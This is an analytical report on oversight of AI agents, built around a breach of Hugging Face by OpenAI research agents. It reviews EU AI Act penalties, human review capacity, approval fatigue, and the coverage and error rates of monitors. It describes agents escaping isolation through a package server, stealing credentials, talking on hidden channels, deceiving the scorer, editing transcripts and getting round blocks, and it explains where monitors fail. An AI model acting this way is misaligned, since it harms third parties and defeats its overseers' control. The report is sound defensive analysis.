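These terms were suited to explaining why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but much less to explaining why nobody stopped them, because the investigation did not cover how OpenAI handled the alerts. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why responders advised against stopping the run on 27 June and of what happened between the alert and the shutdown on 19 July. The three investigators also had only six days at OpenAI's offices, a short time to study hundreds of agents with very long transcripts.

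An invited investigator has to accept limits like these or decline the work. If the Act applies, however, the AI Office could use Article 91 to request the on-call messages from 27 June or the exact time of the order to stop on 19 July, and a misleading answer could lead to a fine. An outsider could then measure, for the first time, how long OpenAI took to decide. METR's report is public, but the AI Office doesn't have to publish what it learns.

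### Penalties as a reason to build an off switch

It may be unfair to criticise these rules for being enforced after an incident. The prospect of a penalty under the AI Act could lead companies to build monitors and off switches long before one happens, just as building inspections give owners a reason to install sprinklers. Nobody at the Commission would then need to act during the incident.

Article 101 supports this argument because it punishes negligence. A company that let agents run for days with no way to stop them would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care. The fines can also be large. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

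Under Article 93(3), a company in dialogue with the AI Office can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. For example, a company could promise to halt any run within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless staff can explain the alert. It could extend that promise to research environments and use surprise drills to show that it can keep it. This would give the vague duty to mitigate risk a time limit that an auditor can test.

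The power has two weaknesses. Under this paragraph, the Commission can't impose commitments that the company hasn't offered. Article 101 also doesn't list breaking a commitment as a separate ground for a fine, so to impose one the Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the Act in some other way.

A fine's deterrent effect depends on its probability as well as its size. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum fine is €600 million. If it has a 10% chance each year of a serious breach, and one breach in four leads to the maximum fine, the expected cost is 0.10 × 0.25 × €600 million, or €15 million a year. Controls that halved the number of breaches would save it €7.5 million a year in expected fines. If they cost more than that, the company would need another reason to buy them, such as its reputation or the risk of lawsuits.

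The Commission's record of enforcing the Digital Services Act suggests that the probability could be low at first. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for large platforms in August 2023, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The first fine, €120 million for X, came in December 2025. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a safety organisation, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". SaferAI and others have urged the Commission to use its penalties. The Trump administration has criticised European fines on American technology companies, which may make the Commission more cautious.

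Penalties can also discourage companies from looking for breaches. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts, which produced evidence that a regulator might use against it. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* questions whether this will hold in practice. Regulators could reduce the problem by punishing concealment and poor monitoring more severely than incidents that a company finds and reports promptly. Article 101 allows this, since the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement when it sets a fine.

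The dispute over Article 2(8) is the most serious obstacle to deterrence. If the Act doesn't cover tests of unreleased models, a company can reduce its legal risk by protecting its products while leaving its research environment unchanged. The agents in July ran in a research environment. American criminal law may not fill the gap. Fischer and Presta point out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish when an AI system acts by itself.

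OpenAI and Anthropic have strengthened their controls since July without being fined. OpenAI set its responders a 30-minute limit, and both companies gave outside assessors access. This shows that companies will act before regulators force them to, but the threat of fines may not have been the reason. Bad publicity, worried customers and concern about the models themselves could each explain the changes. The improvements also came after the breach, when the duties in Article 55 had already applied for almost a year.

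Lawmakers could require an off switch directly instead of relying on incentives. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 version of SB 53 addressed shutdown only through disclosure and did not require developers to keep the technical ability to do it. Some members of Congress now propose requiring developers to be able to suspend or shut down models that pose severe risks.

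A separate Senate bill, from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A daily fine gives a company a reason to end a violation quickly. But if a five-day breach counted as a single violation, the fine would be at most $1.25 million, too little to make a large AI company build a monitoring system it didn't already want.

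## How many agent actions a person can review

Many safeguards for AI agents, including the human overseers that Article 14 requires for high-risk systems, depend on a person noticing a bad action in time. The July breach gives a rough idea of how much that person would have to read. Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions, which occurred on average every 22 seconds. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need 147 hours, or just over 18 eight-hour shifts.

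Thirty seconds is a reasonable guess for one approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) timed 80 volunteers as they made 960 decisions on requests from an agent. The median decision took 16 seconds when the screen showed only a short description, and 39 seconds when it also showed the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's actions. People can decide faster on everyday actions such as buying travel insurance, which took participants about 8 seconds per decision in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). At these speeds, reviewing the July actions would take between 39 and 189 hours.

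The average also understates the workload on the busiest day. A single reviewer who started with the first action, never slept, and reviewed 2,880 actions a day would have fallen behind on 9 July and caught up by the end of 10 July, when the agents did relatively little. On 11 July the agents took 7,677 actions, which would take 64 hours to review. If those actions were evenly spaced, the reviewer would have reached the agents' first command on a Hugging Face server about 27 hours after they ran it. By midnight the reviewer would have been 40 hours behind.

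Three people reviewing at the same time could have kept up even on 11 July. A large company can afford that if it knows which agents to watch.

### The harmless runs

OpenAI had no way to know in advance which of its tens of thousands of agents would attack Hugging Face, so a reviewer looking for the roughly 700 that did would have had to read the other agents' runs too.

If there were 20,000 runs, a low figure, and each produced 25 actions, the average number recovered per attacking agent, there would be 500,000 actions to review. At 30 seconds each, that would take 4,167 hours, or 521 eight-hour shifts. This estimate is probably far too low, because the recovered actions are only part of what the agents did. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model took about 1,800 actions before it found a real company. If all 20,000 runs were that long, reviewing them would take 300,000 hours, a year's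 work for about 170 people.

Security teams have long had a smaller version of this problem. Analysts check alerts raised by software instead of reading every event on their networks. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at close to 1,000. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) gives a much higher figure for a typical large company, over 17,000 a week, more than half of them false. Companies count alerts differently, so these figures are rough.

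A reviewer can approve a request in thirty seconds, but finding out whether a strange one is dangerous takes longer. According to *SherAgent* (2026), an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert, and over half of the 596 alerts in its sample were of a kind the team had not seen before. A hundred high-severity alerts would fill two to four analyst shifts. If just 1% of the recovered July actions had needed a similar investigation, the work would have taken between 29 and 59 hours.

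### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Reviewers may stop paying attention even when they have enough time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop looking closely at what they approve. Security analysts have the same trouble with alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) measures this alert fatigue partly by how far an analyst's accuracy has fallen since the start of a shift. Even reviewers who aren't tired can show a related problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

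Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But some actions run without any review, because 62% of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks off.

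Anthropic also tested how well these approvals catch dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have caught 943.

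Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. The testers worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so engineers responsible for a live system would probably do better. The testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the quickest to click, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. The figure for the start of a session is more worrying, because it suggests shorter queues and regular breaks would bring a tired reviewer back only to about 17%.

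Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to work out how often a system should ask a person who tires. The simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews and then gets worse with each one. After ℓ reviews, the chance of judging a dangerous action correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

If C is 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum of 20% after 65 reviews. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of them dangerous. A larger share of the dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer (57%) than when it sent only the riskiest 64% and let the rest run unchecked (42%).

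This result follows from the assumed formula, as Turan acknowledges. Anthropic's testers suggest a curve that starts near 17% instead of 100%. A reviewer who starts that low has much less attention to lose, so asking less often would help less than the simulation implies.

Yan's experiment gives another reason for doubt. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the seven. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when the assistant asked.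 Yan recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended, so the difference between the groups may not be due to the rules. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the results, because the 18 actions took only a few minutes.

People also overestimate how well they check an agent's work. In the survey for *Are You Sure?* (2026), 97% of users trusted AI agents to perform tasks correctly and about 75% felt sure they could spot problems, but only 24% spotted the first security notice in the experiment. One user trusted the AI "to get the logic right" and checked only for small syntax errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect only habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than growing trust.

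### When each step looks harmless

Some requests would get past a rested, careful reviewer with plenty of time. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that may send an outside auditor "summary totals only" from a company's invoices. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, and the request is forbidden only because of what the file contains.

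The experiment compared four screens. Each group of 20 volunteers judged 120 unsafe requests and 120 legitimate ones:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
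| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Showing volunteers more information helped a lot, but it more than doubled the time per decision. Even with every relevant fact on the screen, they still approved about a third of the unsafe requests because they did not put the evidence together. The fourth screen included some of the conclusions they needed to draw, for example that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. This seems to have helped, though the study was too small to rule out chance. It made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. Those tasks had at most 12 steps, all taken by one agent, whereas in July the relevant steps were scattered over hundreds of agents.

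Many of the actions in July would have looked ordinary one at a time. The breach of Hugging Face began when an agent uploaded a dataset, a normal use of the site. Agents posted on the main message board by creating folders in the package server's cache, which required only the permissions they already had for installing software. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum by a developer of oversight software, makes the same point with three commands that read, export and delete data. A company might reasonably permit each command, but together they can amount to theft.

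More reviewers or fewer requests can fix a lack of time, but they don't help a reviewer who can't tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found both problems in reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it collected. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. At least six reports involved both problems.

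Even programmers can check an agent's work and draw the wrong conclusion. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes broken in hidden ways. They were often highly confident even when they had missed the hidden defects. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

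### Reading the record afterwards

Investigators who read the record after a breach don't have to finish before the agent's next action, but they still have to read the text. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all. Three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180 hours, enough to read less than 0.3% of the transcripts.

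The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost roughly $400,000 in model use, or about $300 per transcript. By their last visit, OpenAI had raised their limit to 400 million tokens a minute. On the same assumption, processing the whole collection at that rate would take just over three minutes. The investigators then had to check the agents' analysis, which became the new bottleneck. It ran to more than a thousand pages, was often hard to follow, and often did not put the most important findings near the top.

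METR calls these readers "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two datasets. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to open a draft change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found no case of it misleading them on purpose, but they say they can't rule it out.

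METR judged that the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help. That seems right, and a less reliable account within weeks was more useful than a perfect one years later. But METR's account was incomplete, as were the two companies' own accounts. On 25 September, almost a month after METR published, outside researchers released *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (Swarm traces). Using only traces that the agents had left on public websites, they reported many behaviours that nobody had described before, including agents searching Hugging Face's internal Slack messages and ignoring a warning from the company.

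Hugging Face's report, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), lists "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret" among the things that AI agents have increased. Three experts with a generous budget needed weeks to work out what the agents had been trying to do, so a company can't count on understanding a breach before it interrupts an agent.

### Asking a person less often

These numbers are a reason not to ask a person to approve everything. Some evidence supports asking much less often, and only when the answer matters. The same Claude Code users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their attention. Participants in *Are You Sure?* were also better at noticing attacks in situations they rated as more severe. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves,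 even when its automatic check is running.

One possible rule is to require approval only for actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classified 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A second possible rule is to require approval the first time each run tries to contact a system outside its permitted list. The table applies both rules to the July breach and to the low estimate for all the runs. It assumes that the 0.8% figure holds for hacking tests, which is uncertain, that only the 700 attacking agents tried to contact systems outside their lists, and that each review takes 30 seconds.

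| What needs approval | Recovered July actions | All runs (low estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 17,613 requests, 147 hours | 500,000 requests, 4,167 hours |
| Irreversible actions | 141 requests, 1.2 hours | 4,000 requests, 33 hours |
| Irreversible actions and first outside contact | 841 requests, 7 hours | 4,700 requests, 39 hours |

With both rules, the work falls by 95% for the recovered actions and by 99% for all runs. Two or three people could share the remaining work.

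The first rule alone would have missed most of the breach. According to 凤凰网科技's *揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on TechCrunch, the agents did only dry runs, or simulations, of commands that could have deleted or changed Hugging Face's cloud resources. Most of the harm came from reading and copying secrets. Nobody can undo the theft of a password, but a system that sorts actions by type will usually classify reading a file as harmless.

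The second rule would have done better, because agents were on the internet at least two days before anything leaked from Hugging Face. But they got out through a package server they had permission to use. A check on their stated destination would have let them through, so the check has to happen where traffic leaves the company. If a test never needs the internet, software can refuse every such request and raise an alert. Human approval is useful for contacts that are sometimes legitimate.

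Even an unreliable reviewer could help at such a boundary. If the reviewer refused each bad request with a probability of only 17%, independently of the others, the chance of refusing at least one of the first ten would be 1 − 0.83^10, or 84%. The true chance is lower because the decisions wouldn't be independent in practice. A person who approves the first request will probably approve the next similar one. A single refusal would warn the company if it made somebody look at the whole group of runs. The same reviewer would be nearly useless if used only to keep agents out, because the agents shared what they found and one mistaken approval could have been enough for all of them.

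A refusal doesn't end the run either. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are built to look for another route when a user denies a request. In July, an agent found a way around a network block the same day. Claude Code's automatic check partly addresses this by going back to asking the user about each action after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, which brings in a person once something has clearly gone wrong.

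The approval step also has to be built into the software around the agent, not requested in its instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

Approving plans instead of individual steps cuts the number of reviews further. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the coding agent Devin among the products that work this way. One careful review might then cover hundreds of actions. But in July, the plan for each run would have been to attack one program through one specified flaw, and a reviewer would have had good reason to approve it. The agents dropped that plan when they found the task was impossible. Plan approval protects against this only if something compares the agent's actions with the plan and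 sends the run back to a person when the actions depart from it.

All of these rules rely on someone deciding which actions are risky, and people disagree about that. Turan had a language model judge the 125 coding actions as three different reviewers. The "pragmatic" one called 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. Automatic sorting adds its own errors. When Yan simulated a complete ban on each category of action, the software that sorted the agent's tools failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the banned category, and the user would never have seen a prompt for them.

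A limit on how fast agents can act avoids the sorting problem because it applies to every action alike. At one action every 30 seconds, a single reviewer can keep up while awake and alert. At that rate, the 7,677 actions of 11 July would have taken 64 hours instead of 24. In the inequality, a rate limit lengthens the time to harm but does not speed up detection. It also slows useful work as much as harmful work. The limit has to apply to the group as a whole, because 700 agents that are each allowed one action every ten minutes can still take 70 actions a minute.

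## Monitoring agents while they act

Companies that watch agents in real time rely mostly on automatic monitors because software can read every action. A monitor is often another language model. It receives part of what an agent is doing, along with instructions on what to look for, and returns a verdict. The verdict may be wrong or late, and sometimes there is none because nobody connected the monitor to the run that went wrong.

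### What a monitor can read

Most blocking monitors read the action an agent proposes. A command that deletes a database is easy to recognise, but one that runs a script is harder to judge because the harm is inside the script. Anthropic therefore instructs the monitor in Claude Code to judge the script's contents if the agent wrote it earlier in the session. A monitor that reads actions one at a time can still miss a theft carried out through a series of ordinary steps, as human reviewers do.

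An agent's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Developers call automated reading of this text chain-of-thought monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), it can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The July agents were very frank in their reasoning. According to METR, one wrote "We've found other agents!" when it came across the message board. Others openly discussed how to deceive the scorer.

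Usually only the company running a model can read its reasoning, so Hugging Face could not have used it. The reasoning also becomes less useful for monitoring if the model learns to leave its intentions out. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and made the model hide its intent. Developers who want to keep monitoring a model's reasoning therefore shouldn't reward it for reasoning that looks innocent. METR says OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning.

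Monitoring network traffic doesn't require understanding the agent, and a monitor can raise an alert within seconds of a connection that a test doesn't need. In July, however, a monitor would have had to distinguish the agents' requests from the package server's routine ones. Traffic reveals even less about an agent that is allowed to browse the web.

Monitors can also watch how agents use credentials, for instance by flagging a key that appears on an unfamiliar machine. The alert of 19 July was of this type. Such alerts tend to come late, because the theft has already happened. They are also hard to trace to a particular run when many runs share one credential, as they did at OpenAI until July. A decoy key avoids most false alarms because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, but it triggers an alert only if an agent finds it and tries it. OpenAI is adding tripwires of this kind.

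Some misconduct is visible only across many runs. The agents on the main message board sent each other more than nine messages and files a minute on average, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. A simple count of the runs that left new folders on a server meant for fetching software might have revealed this within hours. But OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, so monitoring has to distinguish the channels the company allows from those it doesn't.

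### Checking before or after the action

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the blocking monitor in Codex, which reviews only actions that would cross the agent's sandbox boundary. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The monitor approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, Codex would have had to interrupt somebody for all 720 actions.

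The reviewer also considers what the user wants. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised that action.

Claude Code can read files and edit them inside the project without a check. Most other actions go through an automatic two-stage check. A fast filter gives only a yes-or-no result, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flags. The fast filter alone would block 8.5% of legitimate actions. The slower stage reduces this to 0.4%, but it also clears some actions that the filter correctly flagged, which raises the share of real dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses to make the product usable.

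Checking every action before it runs would slow agents down. If each check took two seconds, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would wait 33 minutes if the monitor checked all of them, but less than two and a half minutes if it checked 7.2%, the share in OpenAI's snapshot. The checks seem to need little extra computing. Anthropic says its check uses a small number of extra tokens per action, and in August it stopped charging most subscribers for them.

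An after-the-fact monitor doesn't delay the agent, and it can use later actions to interpret earlier ones. But it can prevent only harm that comes after its alert. OpenAI aims for its reasoning monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. In July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the first leak. An alert 30 minutes after the leak would have come four minutes after that post, but almost 11 hours before the first command on a Hugging Face server.

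Some evidence suggests that blocking monitors prevent harm in ordinary use. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with an automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also describes a case in its own offices in which the check flagged an agent's commands before they ran. The agent had tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 groups of containers and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips.

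### Published error rates

*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested Claude Code's check on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits of the agent's permission were not. The table's last row comes from a summary of that study, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The other rows are the two companies' own results.

| Monitor | Test cases | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms |
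|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% | At most 0.9% of reviewed real actions |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Synthetic attacks using planted instructions | 0.7% | As above |
| OpenAI's auto-review | Whole runs from a difficult monitoring benchmark | 3.9% | As above |
| Claude Code's check | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
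| Claude Code's check | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | As above |
| Claude Code's check, improved version | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% | Not given |
| Claude Code's check | 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |

OpenAI's 0.9% figure is the share of actions that the reviewer rejected although users had approved them. It is the maximum share of mistaken rejections, because some of those users were probably wrong to approve the actions.

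The rates vary mainly because the cases differ in difficulty. Anthropic reviewed its misses and found that the check usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The independent study built its tasks around this weakness, so its 81% is probably far too pessimistic for everyday use. Anthropic's 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

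Results on synthetic attacks may be too optimistic. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, planted instructions succeeded in 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and in 5.83% with auto-review on. Auto-review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, far less than the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test would suggest. The comparison is limited because Anthropic competes with OpenAI, the test used different attacks and another company's browser tools, and OpenAI has since updated auto-review. Even so, a customer shouldn't assume that a developer's catch rate will hold in a different setting.

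The agents in the July breach clearly had no authorisation to enter Hugging Face. But a hacking test authorises attacks on one target, so the same command can be permitted against that target and criminal against another. OpenAI says its product filters would have flagged the agents' outputs in ExploitGym as unsafe. Those filters would presumably have flagged many permitted attacks too, so a monitor for these tests has to check what an agent is attacking.

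### Why most alerts about rare events are false

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It produces 9 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so only one alert in 557 is real. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them would take analysts more than 100 eight-hour shifts. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.0009%.

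The same error rate is much less of a problem for a monitor that blocks actions. In this example, it would block 5,000 legitimate actions each day, and the agents would mostly find another way to do the work. Anthropic notes that after a false alarm from its own check, the agent usually has to retry only once. A company could therefore use this monitor to block actions, but could not page a person for every flag.

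Accuracy on a test with many bad cases can hide this problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for runs in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it hasn't. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of these false claims, and half of its flags were right. This implies that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. If only ten runs in a million contained one, a detector with the same error rates would find about seven of them among some 54,000 false alarms. The study recommends using the detector only to decide which runs a person should look at first.

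The company can greatly reduce false alerts by alerting only when a single run collects five flags. Suppose the million actions come from 10,000 runs of 100 actions each. A harmless run then receives 0.5 false flags on average, and very few harmless runs will collect five by chance. If all ten harmful actions belong to one run, that run will almost certainly collect at least five.

This rule fails if each of the ten harmful actions is in a different run, because each of those runs looks almost the same as a harmless one. The company can solve this by linking runs that use the same credential or contact the same address. Suppose this produces 1,000 groups of ten runs, with all ten harmful actions in one group. A harmless group has five false flags on average, while the harmful group has about 14 flags in total. The company could then send an alert when a group reaches 12 flags.

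| When the system sends an alert | Where the harmful actions are | False alerts a day | Chance of a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every flag | Anywhere | About 5,000 | Almost certain |
| At five flags in one run | All in one run | 1 or 2 | Over 99% |
| At five flags in one run | Spread over ten runs | 1 or 2 | Under 2% |
| At twelve flags in one group | Spread over ten linked runs | About 5 | 85% |

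Real results would be worse, because the calculation assumes that false flags are independent, but in practice one unusual, permitted job may trigger dozens of them. Waiting for more flags also delays detection, and the harm may be done before the twelfth appears.

Hugging Face found the July intrusion by correlating signals like this, but probably not until about two days after the first leak.

Grouping doesn't guarantee a short list either. Hugging Face's published replay arranges the 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, with fewer than three actions in each on average. Responders need something closer to one case for the whole attack. Freitas and Gharib (2026) describe a Microsoft system designed to do this. It puts alerts, events, user behaviour and information about known threats on one timeline, which an AI agent continuously searches for missing parts of an attack.

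A company's security and alignment teams may also have to combine what they know. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the incident primarily as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Reading the agents' reasoning might have helped the 27 June responders judge whether the port sweep was part of the test.

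### Runs that no monitor reads

Better accuracy doesn't help with actions that a monitor never receives. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports that 115 of 142 dangerous actions went through. The check examined 64 of these and wrongly allowed them. The other 51 never reached it, many of them apparently because Claude Code lets agents edit project files without a check. Even a perfect monitor in the same position would have missed those 51, which were 36% of all the dangerous actions.

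The same gap exists in Codex, where a user can set the approval policy to "never". According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, "there is nothing to review" in that case. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model may do something harmful inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never sees it, so they recommend adding chain-of-thought monitoring.

The problem was much larger in July. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but it concentrated on coding rather than research workloads such as ExploitGym, so it didn't use its monitors on the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

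A company in this position gains far more from extending a monitor to more runs than from making it more accurate. Suppose a monitor reads 20% of runs and catches 90% of the misconduct in them, or 18% of all misconduct. If it caught 99% of the misconduct in the runs it reads, the total would rise to just under 20%. If the original monitor read every run, the total would rise to 90%. OpenAI now aims to monitor all workloads in which a model has tools, and was still extending coverage when it published its report in August.

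### Would the current monitor have caught the July breach?

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first leak, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. By then the agents had been on the internet for more than 52 hours, so even a fairly slow monitor could have paged the team in time.

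The strongest evidence that a monitor could have caught the agents is how frankly they reasoned. Their number also helps, since 53 of them posted on the main board in the first three hours. If a monitor had a 10% chance of catching each one, and those chances were independent, its chance of catching at least one would have been 1 − 0.9^53, or 99.6%. The true figure would be lower, because agents running on the same model tend to reason alike and a monitor may miss the same thing in all of them. But the monitor would still have had more than a day after those three hours to catch one.

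The claim may be an understatement. On 8 May, during training, an agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. A monitor that covered training runs might have flagged the attempt two months before the breach.

However, OpenAI made the claim with hindsight. It says it has made its retrospective reviews better at recognising the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. It doesn't say whether it has improved the live monitor too, but a company that had spent weeks studying an attack would be unlikely to deploy a monitor that missed it. Catching a known attack is also weaker evidence that a monitor works than catching a new one.

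OpenAI's report doesn't give the time when the monitor would have paged staff, the number of runs behind the claim or the false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters especially because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to carry out attacks. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would also have paged them more than a day early, but they would soon have learned to ignore it.

Outsiders can't easily check the claim. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that the report contains essentially no verbatim model reasoning, so readers can't judge how obvious the warning signs were. METR published some of that reasoning but did not assess OpenAI's safeguards.

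The claim is probably true about detection. OpenAI could make the claim much more convincing by running the monitor on transcripts that nobody used to develop it, including transcripts of ordinary hacking tests, and publishing when and how often it would have paged someone. Even if the monitor had paged someone, people would have needed to respond better than they did to the alert of 27 June.

### Keeping records out of agents' reach

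A monitor that reads a false record can reach the wrong verdict even if its reasoning is sound. METR found that agents had altered parts of at least 96 transcripts, roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The alterations it saw were small and obvious tests, meant to deceive the automatic scorer and not people. METR may have missed others, because its automatic search failed to find some alterations that the investigators already knew about, and more extensive ones could be harder to spot.

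OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately use. This could be consistent with METR's finding if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR received, but neither report compares the two. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing and did not check its claims. Since the monitors on these runs were limited, altered records probably made little difference to how long the July breach lasted. Altered records could matter much more once companies rely on automatic monitors to stop agents.

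Some of the agents realised that they could edit or delete logs inside their containers, but concluded that the record that mattered was kept elsewhere. Companies should ensure that it always is, by having a separate system record each action and send it straight to a store where agents can't write. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm, so even if the store is on a different server, no machine the agents can reach should hold its credentials.

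A company can also check independent records against each other. If an agent's log shows a short wait while the network equipment shows a large upload, the company should trust the equipment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* similarly predicts that large improvements in dealing with false claims of success will come from comparing an agent's account with the state of its environment, not from reading the text more closely.

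### A minimum specification

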